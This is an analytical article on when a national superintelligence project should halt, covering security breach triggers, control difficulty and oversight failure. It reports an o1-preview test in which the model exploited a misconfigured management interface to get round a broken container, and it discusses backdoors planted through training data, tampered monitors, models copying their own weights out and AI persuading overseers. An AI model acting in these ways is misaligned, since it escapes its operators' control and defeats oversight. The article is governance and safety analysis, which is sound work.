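# When should a national superintelligence project halt? Triggers based on security breaches, control difficulty and oversight failure

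## What is a halt condition for a superintelligence project?

A halt condition is evidence, named in advance, that obliges a project to suspend some or all of its work. The suspension lasts until the project meets a resumption condition, which it also wrote in advance. A national superintelligence project is one that a government runs itself, or directs through private companies, to build superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such project appears to exist yet, so the practical evidence on halting comes mostly from private AI developers and other high-risk programmes.

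*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a US firm concerned with AI and national security. They wanted any national project to be able to stop if someone had seriously breached its security, if the system it was working towards looked too hard to control, or if oversight was close to failing.

Only the older sense of "superintelligence" matters for the question of halting, but since September 2026 the word has also had an official meaning in the United States. President Trump signed an order that month, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term applies to whatever US law already counts as AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a legal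 commentary, gives the legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, which would include a spam filter. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and kept the same programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). When Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote the same month that superintelligence is arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he was not using the word in the President's sense.

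### What there is to stop

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, begins as a network of adjustable numbers, usually many billions of them. The developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, using specialised chips in a data centre to adjust the numbers after each round of attempts so that the predictions improve. Further training rewards the model for following instructions and finishing tasks, such as writing code that runs. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Harris and Harris think such a theft would immediately erase a developer's lead in basic training.

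During and after training, staff and outside evaluators test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack, and whether it tries to deceive them. The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model before its public release, or without ever releasing it. Much of that use is for AI research. Harris and Harris describe the leading companies' plan as a loop in which they build AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that can automate AI research, use them to build better agents, and repeat the process.

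A halt could apply to a training run, the move to a larger one, the internal use of a finished model, the permissions given to its agents, or automated research. Keeping a model off the market would leave much of the danger in place. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists several ways disaster could happen before any release. A thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or its own developers could misuse it. A powerful enough model could copy itself off its developer's machines before its training is complete. A secret government project might never release a model, in which case a halt could only have an effect at these earlier stages.

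Control is the ability to keep an AI system's actions within what its operators intend, and to correct or stop it. Containment is a narrower term for the technical barriers that keep the system inside its assigned computing environment. Harris and Harris describe a test of o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, that shows how a system can get past a barrier without any malice. The model had to recover a hidden piece of text from a software container, a walled-off compartment on a computer, but a bug kept the container from starting. The model scanned the network and found a management interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It used that interface to launch a new container that printed the text, completing the task in a way the testers had not intended.

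Harris and Harris doubt that containment would hold a superintelligence with its own goals for long. They still want it, because catching a weaker system copying its own weights would warn the project of what was coming. On this view, containment is partly a way to get the evidence that a halt depends on.

Oversight means that people and automated monitors check the AI system, and that the project's leaders answer to elected officials or some other authority. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people who want to go ahead have to make this argument.

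### The three triggers

Harris and Harris spent twelve months on their investigation and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the top AI companies. They also joined a team of former operators who searched a working data centre for ways to cripple it. This is a good method for finding out how a spy or saboteur would get in, but a weaker one for predicting how a machine that nobody has built would behave. Many of the interviewees are anonymous and the published text has long redactions, so an outsider cannot retrace much of the reasoning.

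Harris and Harris write that the project must be able to halt on any of three triggers: "security data that suggests a serious breach", technical evidence that controlling a superintelligence "will be too difficult under current conditions", or signs that the project's oversight is "at serious risk of failing". The triggers appear in one sentence on page 47, in the recommendations on the project's chain of command. Harris and Harris add that the project has to build in these checks well before it needs them. The sentence gives no thresholds for how serious a breach has to be or how much difficulty is too much.

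Under this wording, a project would have to act before anyone had proof of failure, because security data need only suggest a breach and oversight need only be at risk. The control trigger is a forecast about a system that does not yet exist, based on evidence from existing systems. The phrase "under current conditions" allows the project to resume if better control techniques change those conditions. However, the wording requires only the ability to halt, which a project could have and never use. To turn the three triggers into halt conditions, somebody has to add an obligation to halt and thresholds that determine when it applies.

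The security trigger shows why the missing thresholds matter. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company. If they are right, a national project that took over those companies' staff, code and machines might meet the security trigger on its first day. They recommend new, secured sites, which would protect the machines much more than the people. If the project is to start at all, "serious" has to mean something worse than the penetration they already assume.

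Harris and Harris offer this list even though they consider it imperative that the United States move quickly, hold that the race with China has already begun, and make a substantial lead over China the project's top priority. They want that lead partly to have time to work out how to control superintelligence. They warn that pushing forward could do more harm than good if superintelligence is very close and the tools to control it are not ready, and they want to keep open the choice not to build it at all.

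Harris and Harris insist on early preparation because they think growing AI capability drives all three problems and the jumps from one to the next could be short. At some point the AI becomes so capable that stealing or destroying it is a strategic priority for China. If it gets somewhat more capable, it becomes dangerously hard to control, and beyond that it gives whoever does control it more power than existing checks and balances can handle. Checks and balances take time to develop, so a project that designed its oversight only after its first security crisis might be too late.

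The problems can also cause or worsen one another. A foreign agency with access to the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that it can trigger later, turning a lapse in security into a loss of control. Secrecy protects the project from spies, but it also limits how many people know what the project is doing, which makes abuse of power easier. An AI that is good at persuasion could use that skill on its own overseers.

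This does not establish that the problems will come quickly. Harris and Harris say only that they "could", and do not estimate the intervals. But the case for writing the conditions early does not depend on speed. If the problems come slowly, the project can revise its rules at leisure. If they come quickly and no rules exist, its leaders will have to write them during an emergency, when they will have every reason to conclude that the evidence does not quite justify a halt.

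### A fuller design

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's report, written in September 2025 for the Pivotal Fellowship, examines a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas, a lower bar than superintelligence. The report draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It takes no position on whether such a government takeover is likely or wise.

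Pause protocols are one of her seven safety features. The other six are channels for getting bad news to the leadership, a board with binding authority, internal audit and risk monitoring, a division that tracks rival countries, a project on verifying international agreements, and limits on automated research. She also wants the leadership to keep reassessing how hard the control problem is, and to stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence counts against it.

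Her pause protocols include risk thresholds beyond which development *must* halt, an obligation missing from the Gladstone sentence. They also include checkpoints, planned points that the project may pass only with a safety case. With a threshold, work continues until someone detects a danger, so the project can carry on if a test is poor or a model hides its abilities. A checkpoint stops work until someone shows that the next step is safe, so the project stays paused when evidence is thin.

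The Gladstone triggers all work like thresholds. That seems reasonable for a security breach, which is an event somebody can discover. A threshold is less suitable for control, where Harris and Harris themselves expect the warning signs to be ambiguous and easy to dismiss. A checkpoint looks like the better default there, although it adds time at every stage, which a team in a race will resent.

Hastings-Woodhouse also separates the duty to report from the duty to halt. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model's effective compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any capability on a list drawn up beforehand. (Effective compute accounts for both the computing power behind a model and how efficiently its algorithms use that power.) She wants the threshold for reporting to be well below the threshold for halting, so that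 leaders learn of trouble while they still have time to think. She thinks the science of testing models is young, so the project should make better tests an early priority and set its reporting thresholds very cautiously in the meantime.

### Where national projects stand

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse), referring to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The publicly known government bodies that followed have narrower duties than you would expect from their names.

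The most prominent is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) quotes Trump as saying its job is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead. It is a policy task force and does not build AI. It has 120 days to report on subjects including AI risks and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its charter reportedly raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a duty would matter to any halt condition based on security, because officials can't act on a breach they don't know about. The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence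 Task Force, which coordinates law enforcement, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The Genesis Mission comes closer in scale. The White House web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents it as the flagship programme for AI in science, joining 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. US officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, quantum computing and new materials. These projects use AI to do science and do not aim to build superintelligence. Still, Harris and Harris concluded from talks with officials across the government that if one department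 owned a national superintelligence project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. Genesis gives that department practice in running AI work with private companies.

China's intentions are harder to judge. Harris and Harris thought that China's announcement in early 2025 of one trillion yuan for AI infrastructure could be a first step towards a national superintelligence strategy. Spending on data centres is weak evidence of that, because a country might want them for many reasons.

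Americans still disagree about whether the government should take control of AI at all. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants to take it away from oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management.

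For now the administration works through the companies. On 3 December 2026 members of its AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss an accord the companies had signed, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones announced that day requires a company to stop work.

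## Which security breaches should stop the work?

In a security breach, attackers can steal a national project's model or methods, tamper with the model, or disable a data centre. Halting helps a lot after tampering but very little after some kinds of theft. A project with one rule for all breaches will therefore sometimes halt pointlessly and sometimes continue when it is dangerous to do so.

### What a halt achieves

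A thief who copies a model's weights can strip out the model's safeguards and keep the copy for good. Harris and Harris point out that the victim can even fall behind the thief, who adds the stolen work to its own discoveries and still has its whole budget to improve the model. A halt can't recover the stolen copy, but it can protect the next model. If the thief's way in is still open, a project that finishes a stronger model on the same machines will probably lose that one too. The halt should therefore cover the training of successors, and any transfer of weights at the affected site, until investigators find and close the route.

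Taking the stolen model out of use achieves less, because the thief will keep using it anyway. Harris and Harris think a country with far more computing power could still get better results than the thief from the same weights, which is a reason to keep the model running. Hastings-Woodhouse lists weight theft, along with threats of military action and internal power grabs, among the emergencies for which the project should write detailed response plans in advance.

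Theft of methods is harder to stop, and a halt does less about it. Methods are the techniques and know-how that make training more efficient or models more capable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of new methods could build the same model with about a third of the computing power. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could bring a tenfold gain, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

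A project can lock down the servers that hold its weights, but its methods also exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain these methods, and the experts they consulted thought that human routes, such as careless talk at a conference, were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Stopping a training run doesn't undo such leaks or prevent new ones. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means each person knows only the part of the work they need. A short stop might give a project time to reorganise itself that way, but a long one would mostly delay the project.

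As an exception, the project has good reason to stop developing a method further if it would make it much easier to build something dangerous. Most leaks will be less serious. In April 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive demanding an explanation of recent source code leaks, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). A project that had to halt after every code leak might make little progress.

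Tampering is the strongest reason to stop, because afterwards nobody can trust the model. Suppose an attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a rare phrase with some behaviour, and the model learns the pairing. The testers don't know the phrase, so the model passes their tests. Months later, the attacker uses the phrase to trigger the behaviour. A former officer of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American AI superweapon with a Chinese or Russian backdoor in its weights.

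Harris and Harris conclude that control problems and security problems "aren't separable", and they seem right. Developers judge whether they can control a model by testing it and watching what it does. A backdoor makes those tests misleading, and a safety case that rests on them fails without anyone noticing. An attacker could also alter the monitoring software instead of the model, so that no alarm sounds when the model misbehaves.

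Harris and Harris list many places where attackers could tamper, including software libraries, the coding assistants that researchers use, and the firmware on imported chips. They worry especially about baseboard management controllers, small chips that track temperature and power on a server's main board. These chips keep working when the server is off and can read its low-level software. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them.

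Tampering with a model is more dangerous when research is automated, because a model that writes code or prepares training data for its successor could pass the fault on. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model*, part of a draft security standard for AI developers, classes compromised models as a kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. A halt after tampering keeps the suspect model from acting and from shaping the next one, and it gives engineers time to make repairs. If they can work out when the tampering began, they can go back to an earlier copy of the model, check the data and code, and retrain.

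Sabotage usually stops the work by itself. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large AI data centre. The centre's head of security thought it would take six months to a year to get the $2 billion facility running again. The project then has to choose between falling behind and moving its work to a less secure site, where the weights are easier to steal. An attacker might destroy the first site to force this move. The useful halt condition is therefore a ban on restarting at any site below the required security standard.

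Digital sabotage can be made to look like an ordinary fault, for example in a corrupted training run, so a project should treat such faults as tampering until engineers show otherwise. Crude violence usually should not trigger a halt. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a Texas man with throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive and trying to set fire to the company's headquarters, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Such an attack is a serious crime, but it gives no reason to suspect that anyone has tampered with a model or stolen it. Halting after every attack would reward the attackers, including any rival that staged a breach to cause a halt.

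### Why "any penetration" is the wrong test

Harris and Harris believe that China has penetrated the leading American AI companies and that other powers probably have too. They cite insiders who said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said that both went unfixed for months after people reported them.

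But a system can have a flaw that nobody has exploited. Harris and Harris argue that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too, which is plausible but isn't proof. "Penetrated" is also vague, since it could mean an informant in the sales department or permanent access to the machines that train the models.

If Harris and Harris are right, a rule to halt on any penetration would stop a national project on its first day. The project would then have trouble restarting, because no investigation could show that none of the thousands of people involved is an informant. The leaders would probably ignore the rule, and after that they would be unlikely to follow it later. A rule that required a confirmed theft might never halt the project, because competent spies try not to leave evidence that would confirm one.

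A usable trigger has to specify the asset, how much of it an intruder must reach, how strong the evidence must be, and the date from which breaches count. Harris and Harris advise assuming that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret the American companies have, but say this doesn't justify leaking future ones. A project could exclude what the companies lost before it began and apply the trigger only to the weights, data and methods it produces itself.

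In their section on strategy, Harris and Harris also say that the United States should make progress towards a controlled superintelligence only after securing the work. A project could break that condition by moving ahead before its work is secure, even if no intruder gets in.

### Security levels, and who meets them

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND in 2024, provides the usual way to describe how well an AI developer protects its models. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and sets out five security levels (SLs), according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company that one of the co-authors runs. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the defences should probably defeat. The lowest levels deal with amateurs and opportunistic criminals, and SL3 with cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees. A developer at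 SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, while SL5 is for their top-priority operations.

Harris and Harris think superintelligence would almost certainly need SL5, which requires, among other things, a completely isolated network for the weights, routine inspection of devices, and hardware with most of its means of communication disabled. They also note that the levels cover the theft of weights but not sabotage. Methods need a separate scale, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide one, also with five levels. Its top two levels would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communications, some of which might be impossible without government help. A developer could reach SL4 for its weights and still be at the second level for its methods.

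In 2025 no developer was close to the highest security level. One security expert told Harris and Harris that the next generation of models might already need SL4, which would take at least 18 months to two years to implement. A developer that started the day their report came out would have finished in October 2026 at the earliest. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is not enough to keep out a state. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an advanced Anthropic model, on the day the company began its limited release.

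SL5 is still a plan. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposed a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard, with 43 controls. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to arrange. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the standard, is aiming for security against states by 2028 or 2029 and wants developers to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to.

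Governments have guarded secrets for longer than AI companies have, but their networks have problems too. In June 2026 an American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems during a test with the intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had described the model getting into almost all the classified systems in the test within hours, but no agency had confirmed this when IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* appeared. Even the official's milder account means that a project can't assume that putting its computers on a classified network is enough to reach SL5. In May, IAPS's *After Mythos* was still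 recommending a small pilot to find out whether advanced protections for running models are feasible and what they cost.

A developer's security level can also drop while its defences stay the same, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. *The AI Security Landscape*, June 2026 testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes AI agents that carry out complex cyber operations on their own. If criminals get tools that only states used to have, defences that once met SL3 may no longer do so, so a project would have to keep re-testing its sites.

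### Breaches and shortfalls

A project could write two kinds of trigger. It could require a halt after a breach, or whenever security falls below the level a model needs, whether or not anyone has broken in. An example of the second kind is a ban on training any model above a certain capability at a site below SL4.

The shortfall trigger has a big advantage in that it doesn't require catching a spy. Inspectors can examine a building, a network and a list of people with access before there is anything to steal, so the trigger is suitable as a checkpoint.

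This trigger could also halt work from the first day. If a model needs SL5 and nobody can provide SL5 before 2028, nobody may train that model before 2028. But unlike a halt for "penetration", this one comes with a list of things to build, and work on less capable models can continue in the meantime. Its weak point is how models are assigned to security levels. The SL5 Task Force leaves each organisation to designate the models that require SL5, so a project in a hurry could set the threshold above whatever it plans to train next.

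A breach trigger is still necessary, because even SL5 only means that a system could plausibly withstand the best attackers. A project could require the right security level before it trains a model or uses it internally, and then apply a rule like the draft below if a breach happens anyway. The draft requires less proof for tampering than for theft, because continuing to use a corrupted model could do much more harm than an unnecessary pause.

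| What happened | Proof needed | What stops | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the weights of the project's most capable model | More likely than not | Training of successors and transfers of weights at that site | Investigators have closed the route and inspected the site again |
| Someone altered training data, code, chips or weights | Reasonable suspicion based on specific evidence | All use of the affected models, including for research | Engineers have gone back to a clean copy or retrained from checked material |
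| Someone took a method that would make a dangerous model much easier to build | Strong evidence | Research that extends the method | Leaders have cut the number of people who know it |
| An attack disabled a site | The damage itself | Any move to a site below the required level | A site that meets the level is ready |
| An intruder or hostile insider had access, and nobody knows how much | Confirmed access | After 14 days without an answer, everything the person could have altered or copied | Investigators have accounted for the access |

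The 14-day deadline is arbitrary, but the investigation needs some deadline. Without one, it could go on for as long as it suited the people who wanted to keep working.

### Two cases from October 2026

Anthropic pays outside researchers to find flaws in its systems. Researchers at one participating firm, the cybersecurity startup Cathedral, tried for several days to get into Anthropic's software directly and failed. They then set AI agents to work, and in under 12 hours the agents found a way in through business software from other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

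The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and contact details for some customers and partners. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reported that they also reached messages in which staff discussed advanced models. The agents did not reach source code or weights. Anthropic told reporters that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day.

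Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the break-in was. Inc. Russia's account (2026), based on a Washington Post story, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and failing to disclose everything it did during the break-in. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the government, so it benefits if the break-in seems alarming, while Anthropic benefits if it seems minor. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, looked at the findings and called them serious.

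Even if a hostile state had sent the agents, two of the draft rule's conditions would not apply, because nobody copied weights and there is no specific evidence of tampering. The messages about advanced models are harder to judge, because a message can contain a method. The project would have to halt only if they contained a method that was both new and dangerous. Otherwise, it would have 14 days to account for the agents' movements, using its own records rather than what the agents say.

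Anthropic did carry out a small halt, with a condition for resuming. Inc. Russia reports that the company switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers had confirmed that the flaws were fixed. The break-in would also give inspectors a reason to recheck the site's security level, including whether anything connects the business software to the machines that hold the weights.

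On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder hidden in toilet paper in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Someone had put it there about two days earlier, according to The News' *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. The company traced it to an engineer who had worked there since July 2025, dismissed the engineer and called the FBI, which arrested the engineer on 9 October. Investigators found a similar device in the engineer's bag. According to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, the FBI also alleges that the engineer spent about a month asking an AI assistant about meeting rooms and their calendars. The engineer is charged with attempting to intercept conversations and is presumed innocent.

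OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Investigators could not read the encrypted data on the recorder. An executive meeting might cover strategy, security arrangements or a new training method. A theft of methods is therefore suspected, but the evidence is weak, and the draft rule would not require a halt for it.

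OpenAI's statement doesn't address the harder question of tampering. The company said the engineer had not improperly accessed or taken anything, but it didn't say whether the engineer had changed anything. An engineer with 14 months of legitimate access may have been able to alter training code or data without breaking any access rule. A hidden microphone isn't evidence that anyone altered code, so the project could keep running its models at first. But it suggests a hostile insider, so the 14 days would start when the microphone was discovered. Investigators would have to review every change the engineer had made, and if they couldn't finish in time, the project would have to stop running the models those changes affected.

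### Late discovery and weak proof

OpenAI's staff found the recorder quickly, after about two days. Google took much longer to detect uploads by an engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. According to the indictment, the engineer uploaded more than 500 files to personal accounts between May 2022 and May 2023. The engineer pasted the material into a notes app and converted it to PDFs to get past Google's data-loss controls, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. Google learned of uploads only in December 2023, as ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported. That was 19 months after the first upload and seven months after the last.

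A delay like that makes a halt less useful after a theft, because stolen methods become outdated. If efficiency doubles every eight months, then after 19 months a project can get the same result with about a fifth of the computing power it needed at the time of the theft, so a halt would protect very little. Tampering does more damage the longer it goes undetected, because every model the project has since trained on the same data or code is now suspect. A project that discovers old tampering should therefore stop everything built on the altered material, which it can only do if it has kept records of which data, code and models went into each system.

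The last difficulty is a breach that nobody can prove. Suppose an intelligence agency hears from a single source abroad that a rival has the project's weights, but the agency can't check this and won't reveal the source. Harris and Harris's wording requires only evidence that suggests a serious breach, so it would probably cover this tip. If the project halted on every such tip, many of the halts would be needless. The Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, once suspended work over missing disks that had never existed. But a project that waits for proof might not halt until the rival uses the model.

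The project can deal with much of this uncertainty by having inspectors check whether someone could have taken the weights. They can usually establish that, even though they may never learn whether anyone did. If they find an open route, the site no longer meets its required security level, and work there stops until engineers close the route, whether or not the source was right. If they find nothing, the project can continue with somewhat more confidence. The inspectors should come from outside the project, because its own managers have a strong interest in finding nothing. The OpenAI researcher's story of two reported flaws left open for months shows how easily a project can overlook its own weaknesses.

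## What evidence would show that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists, so a project that wants to know whether it could control one has to rely on mathematical arguments, tests of weaker models, and the judgement of the people who build those models. None of this evidence proves that control is impossible, but it can justify a halt, which requires much less than proof.

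### Impossible, or too difficult for now

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that." Evidence that control will be too difficult under current conditions is enough to meet the Gladstone control trigger, even if control has not been shown to be impossible in either sense.

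Those conditions include the techniques researchers have, the security of the machines, and the time left before the next step. Suppose a project needs two years to develop a reliable way to detect deception in its models, but plans to finish a much stronger model in six months. Even if everyone on the staff agreed that the detection problem was solvable, control would still be too difficult under current conditions, and the project should halt until the method works.

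If control were impossible, no project could meet the conditions for resuming work, and the sensible response would be to give up on building superintelligence. But a project can't justify continuing by pointing out that control is possible in principle.

Harris and Harris are themselves optimistic that researchers can solve control well enough for a national project. But they warn against designing the project on the hope that AI systems will stop failing in unpredictable ways, or that the leading alignment researchers are wrong. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

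### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tries to prove that containment is impossible in the strict sense. Its argument starts from the halting problem, where "halt" means that a computer program finishes instead of running forever, not that a project is suspended. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish.

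1. Suppose somebody has built a perfect harm checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input for it. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, once T has finished, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
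4. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer also reveals whether T finishes.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved nobody can do. So no perfect harm checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that the machine could run any program a computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then mean checking all possible programs.

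The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single procedure can check every program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, points out that engineers only need to check the particular program they have. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

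CSER also suggests that engineers could build an advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This suggestion is less convincing now that AI agents spend much of their time writing and running new programs. Still, an agent's operators can decide where its programs run and what they can access. CSER accepts that an AI system might be unpredictable in practice even if no theorem implies that it must be.

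The proof also requires a checker that never makes a mistake and always gives an answer. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the machine when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. A cautious checker that blocked every action it couldn't clear would fail this definition, because it would block many harmless actions. It could still keep people safe, though it would make the machine less useful. They concede that approximate solutions remain possible, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero. They add that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in superintelligence.

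A later paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any non-trivial question about what programs do. It also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that an AI could be safe without anyone being able to prove it within a given formal system. It notes that questions about how a program is built, such as its size, remain decidable. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, but argue that developers could build an AI from a finite set of operations that they have already proved to be aligned. Their proposal also requires the AI always to finish within a limited number of steps.

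The theorem would not apply to a system assembled from proven parts, but nobody builds today's frontier models that way. The theory therefore gives a project little evidence about whether it can control a superintelligence, with one exception. Reviewers can reject the project's safety case without running a test if it depends on an automatic checker that can judge, without error, whether any program a superintelligence writes is safe.

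### Yampolskiy's broader case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that researchers normally check whether a problem is solvable before putting resources into it, and that nobody has done this for the control of superintelligence. He doesn't rely on a single theorem.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments is a paradox. If an AI that is supposed to follow every order is told "Disobey!", it fails whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no system can follow every possible order, but a person couldn't follow that one either. A project mainly needs the AI to stay within its permissions and to stop when its operators tell it to, and an AI that failed only on contradictory orders would still do both.

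A better argument is that control trades off against safety. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. If the car follows orders literally, it stops in the middle of the motorway. A car with some common sense pulls over at the first safe place, and one that infers what the passenger wants drives on to a rest stop with a toilet. The last kind of car doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that exercise would be good for them. The passenger has less control as the machine decides more for itself, but a machine that decides nothing will carry out foolish and malicious orders. The trade-off is real, but Yampolskiy grants that a balance might exist in which a less capable system is still very useful and poses only limited risk.

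Yampolskiy also uses a theorem from control theory. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and an operator who can cut the power doesn't need a model of what the machine is thinking. A superintelligence might foresee the operator's move and get around it, though the theorem doesn't establish whether it could.

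Most of the disagreement is about the standard of safety. Yampolskiy considers the worst case, an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and asks for certainty, because with human extinction at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". No engineering project could meet that standard, so a government that adopted it would never start. A government that accepted some risk would need to know how much it was accepting, which it can't learn from these arguments.

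Yampolskiy quotes several opponents. Yudkowsky objects that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about how hard it is. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an AI they can't control and the proof would make it easier to agree not to build one.

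### Can weaker systems oversee stronger ones?

Experiments can measure how difficult AI systems are to control, but only for systems that already exist. Many developers hope to control superintelligence through scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they don't. If that works, the stronger system becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and so on.

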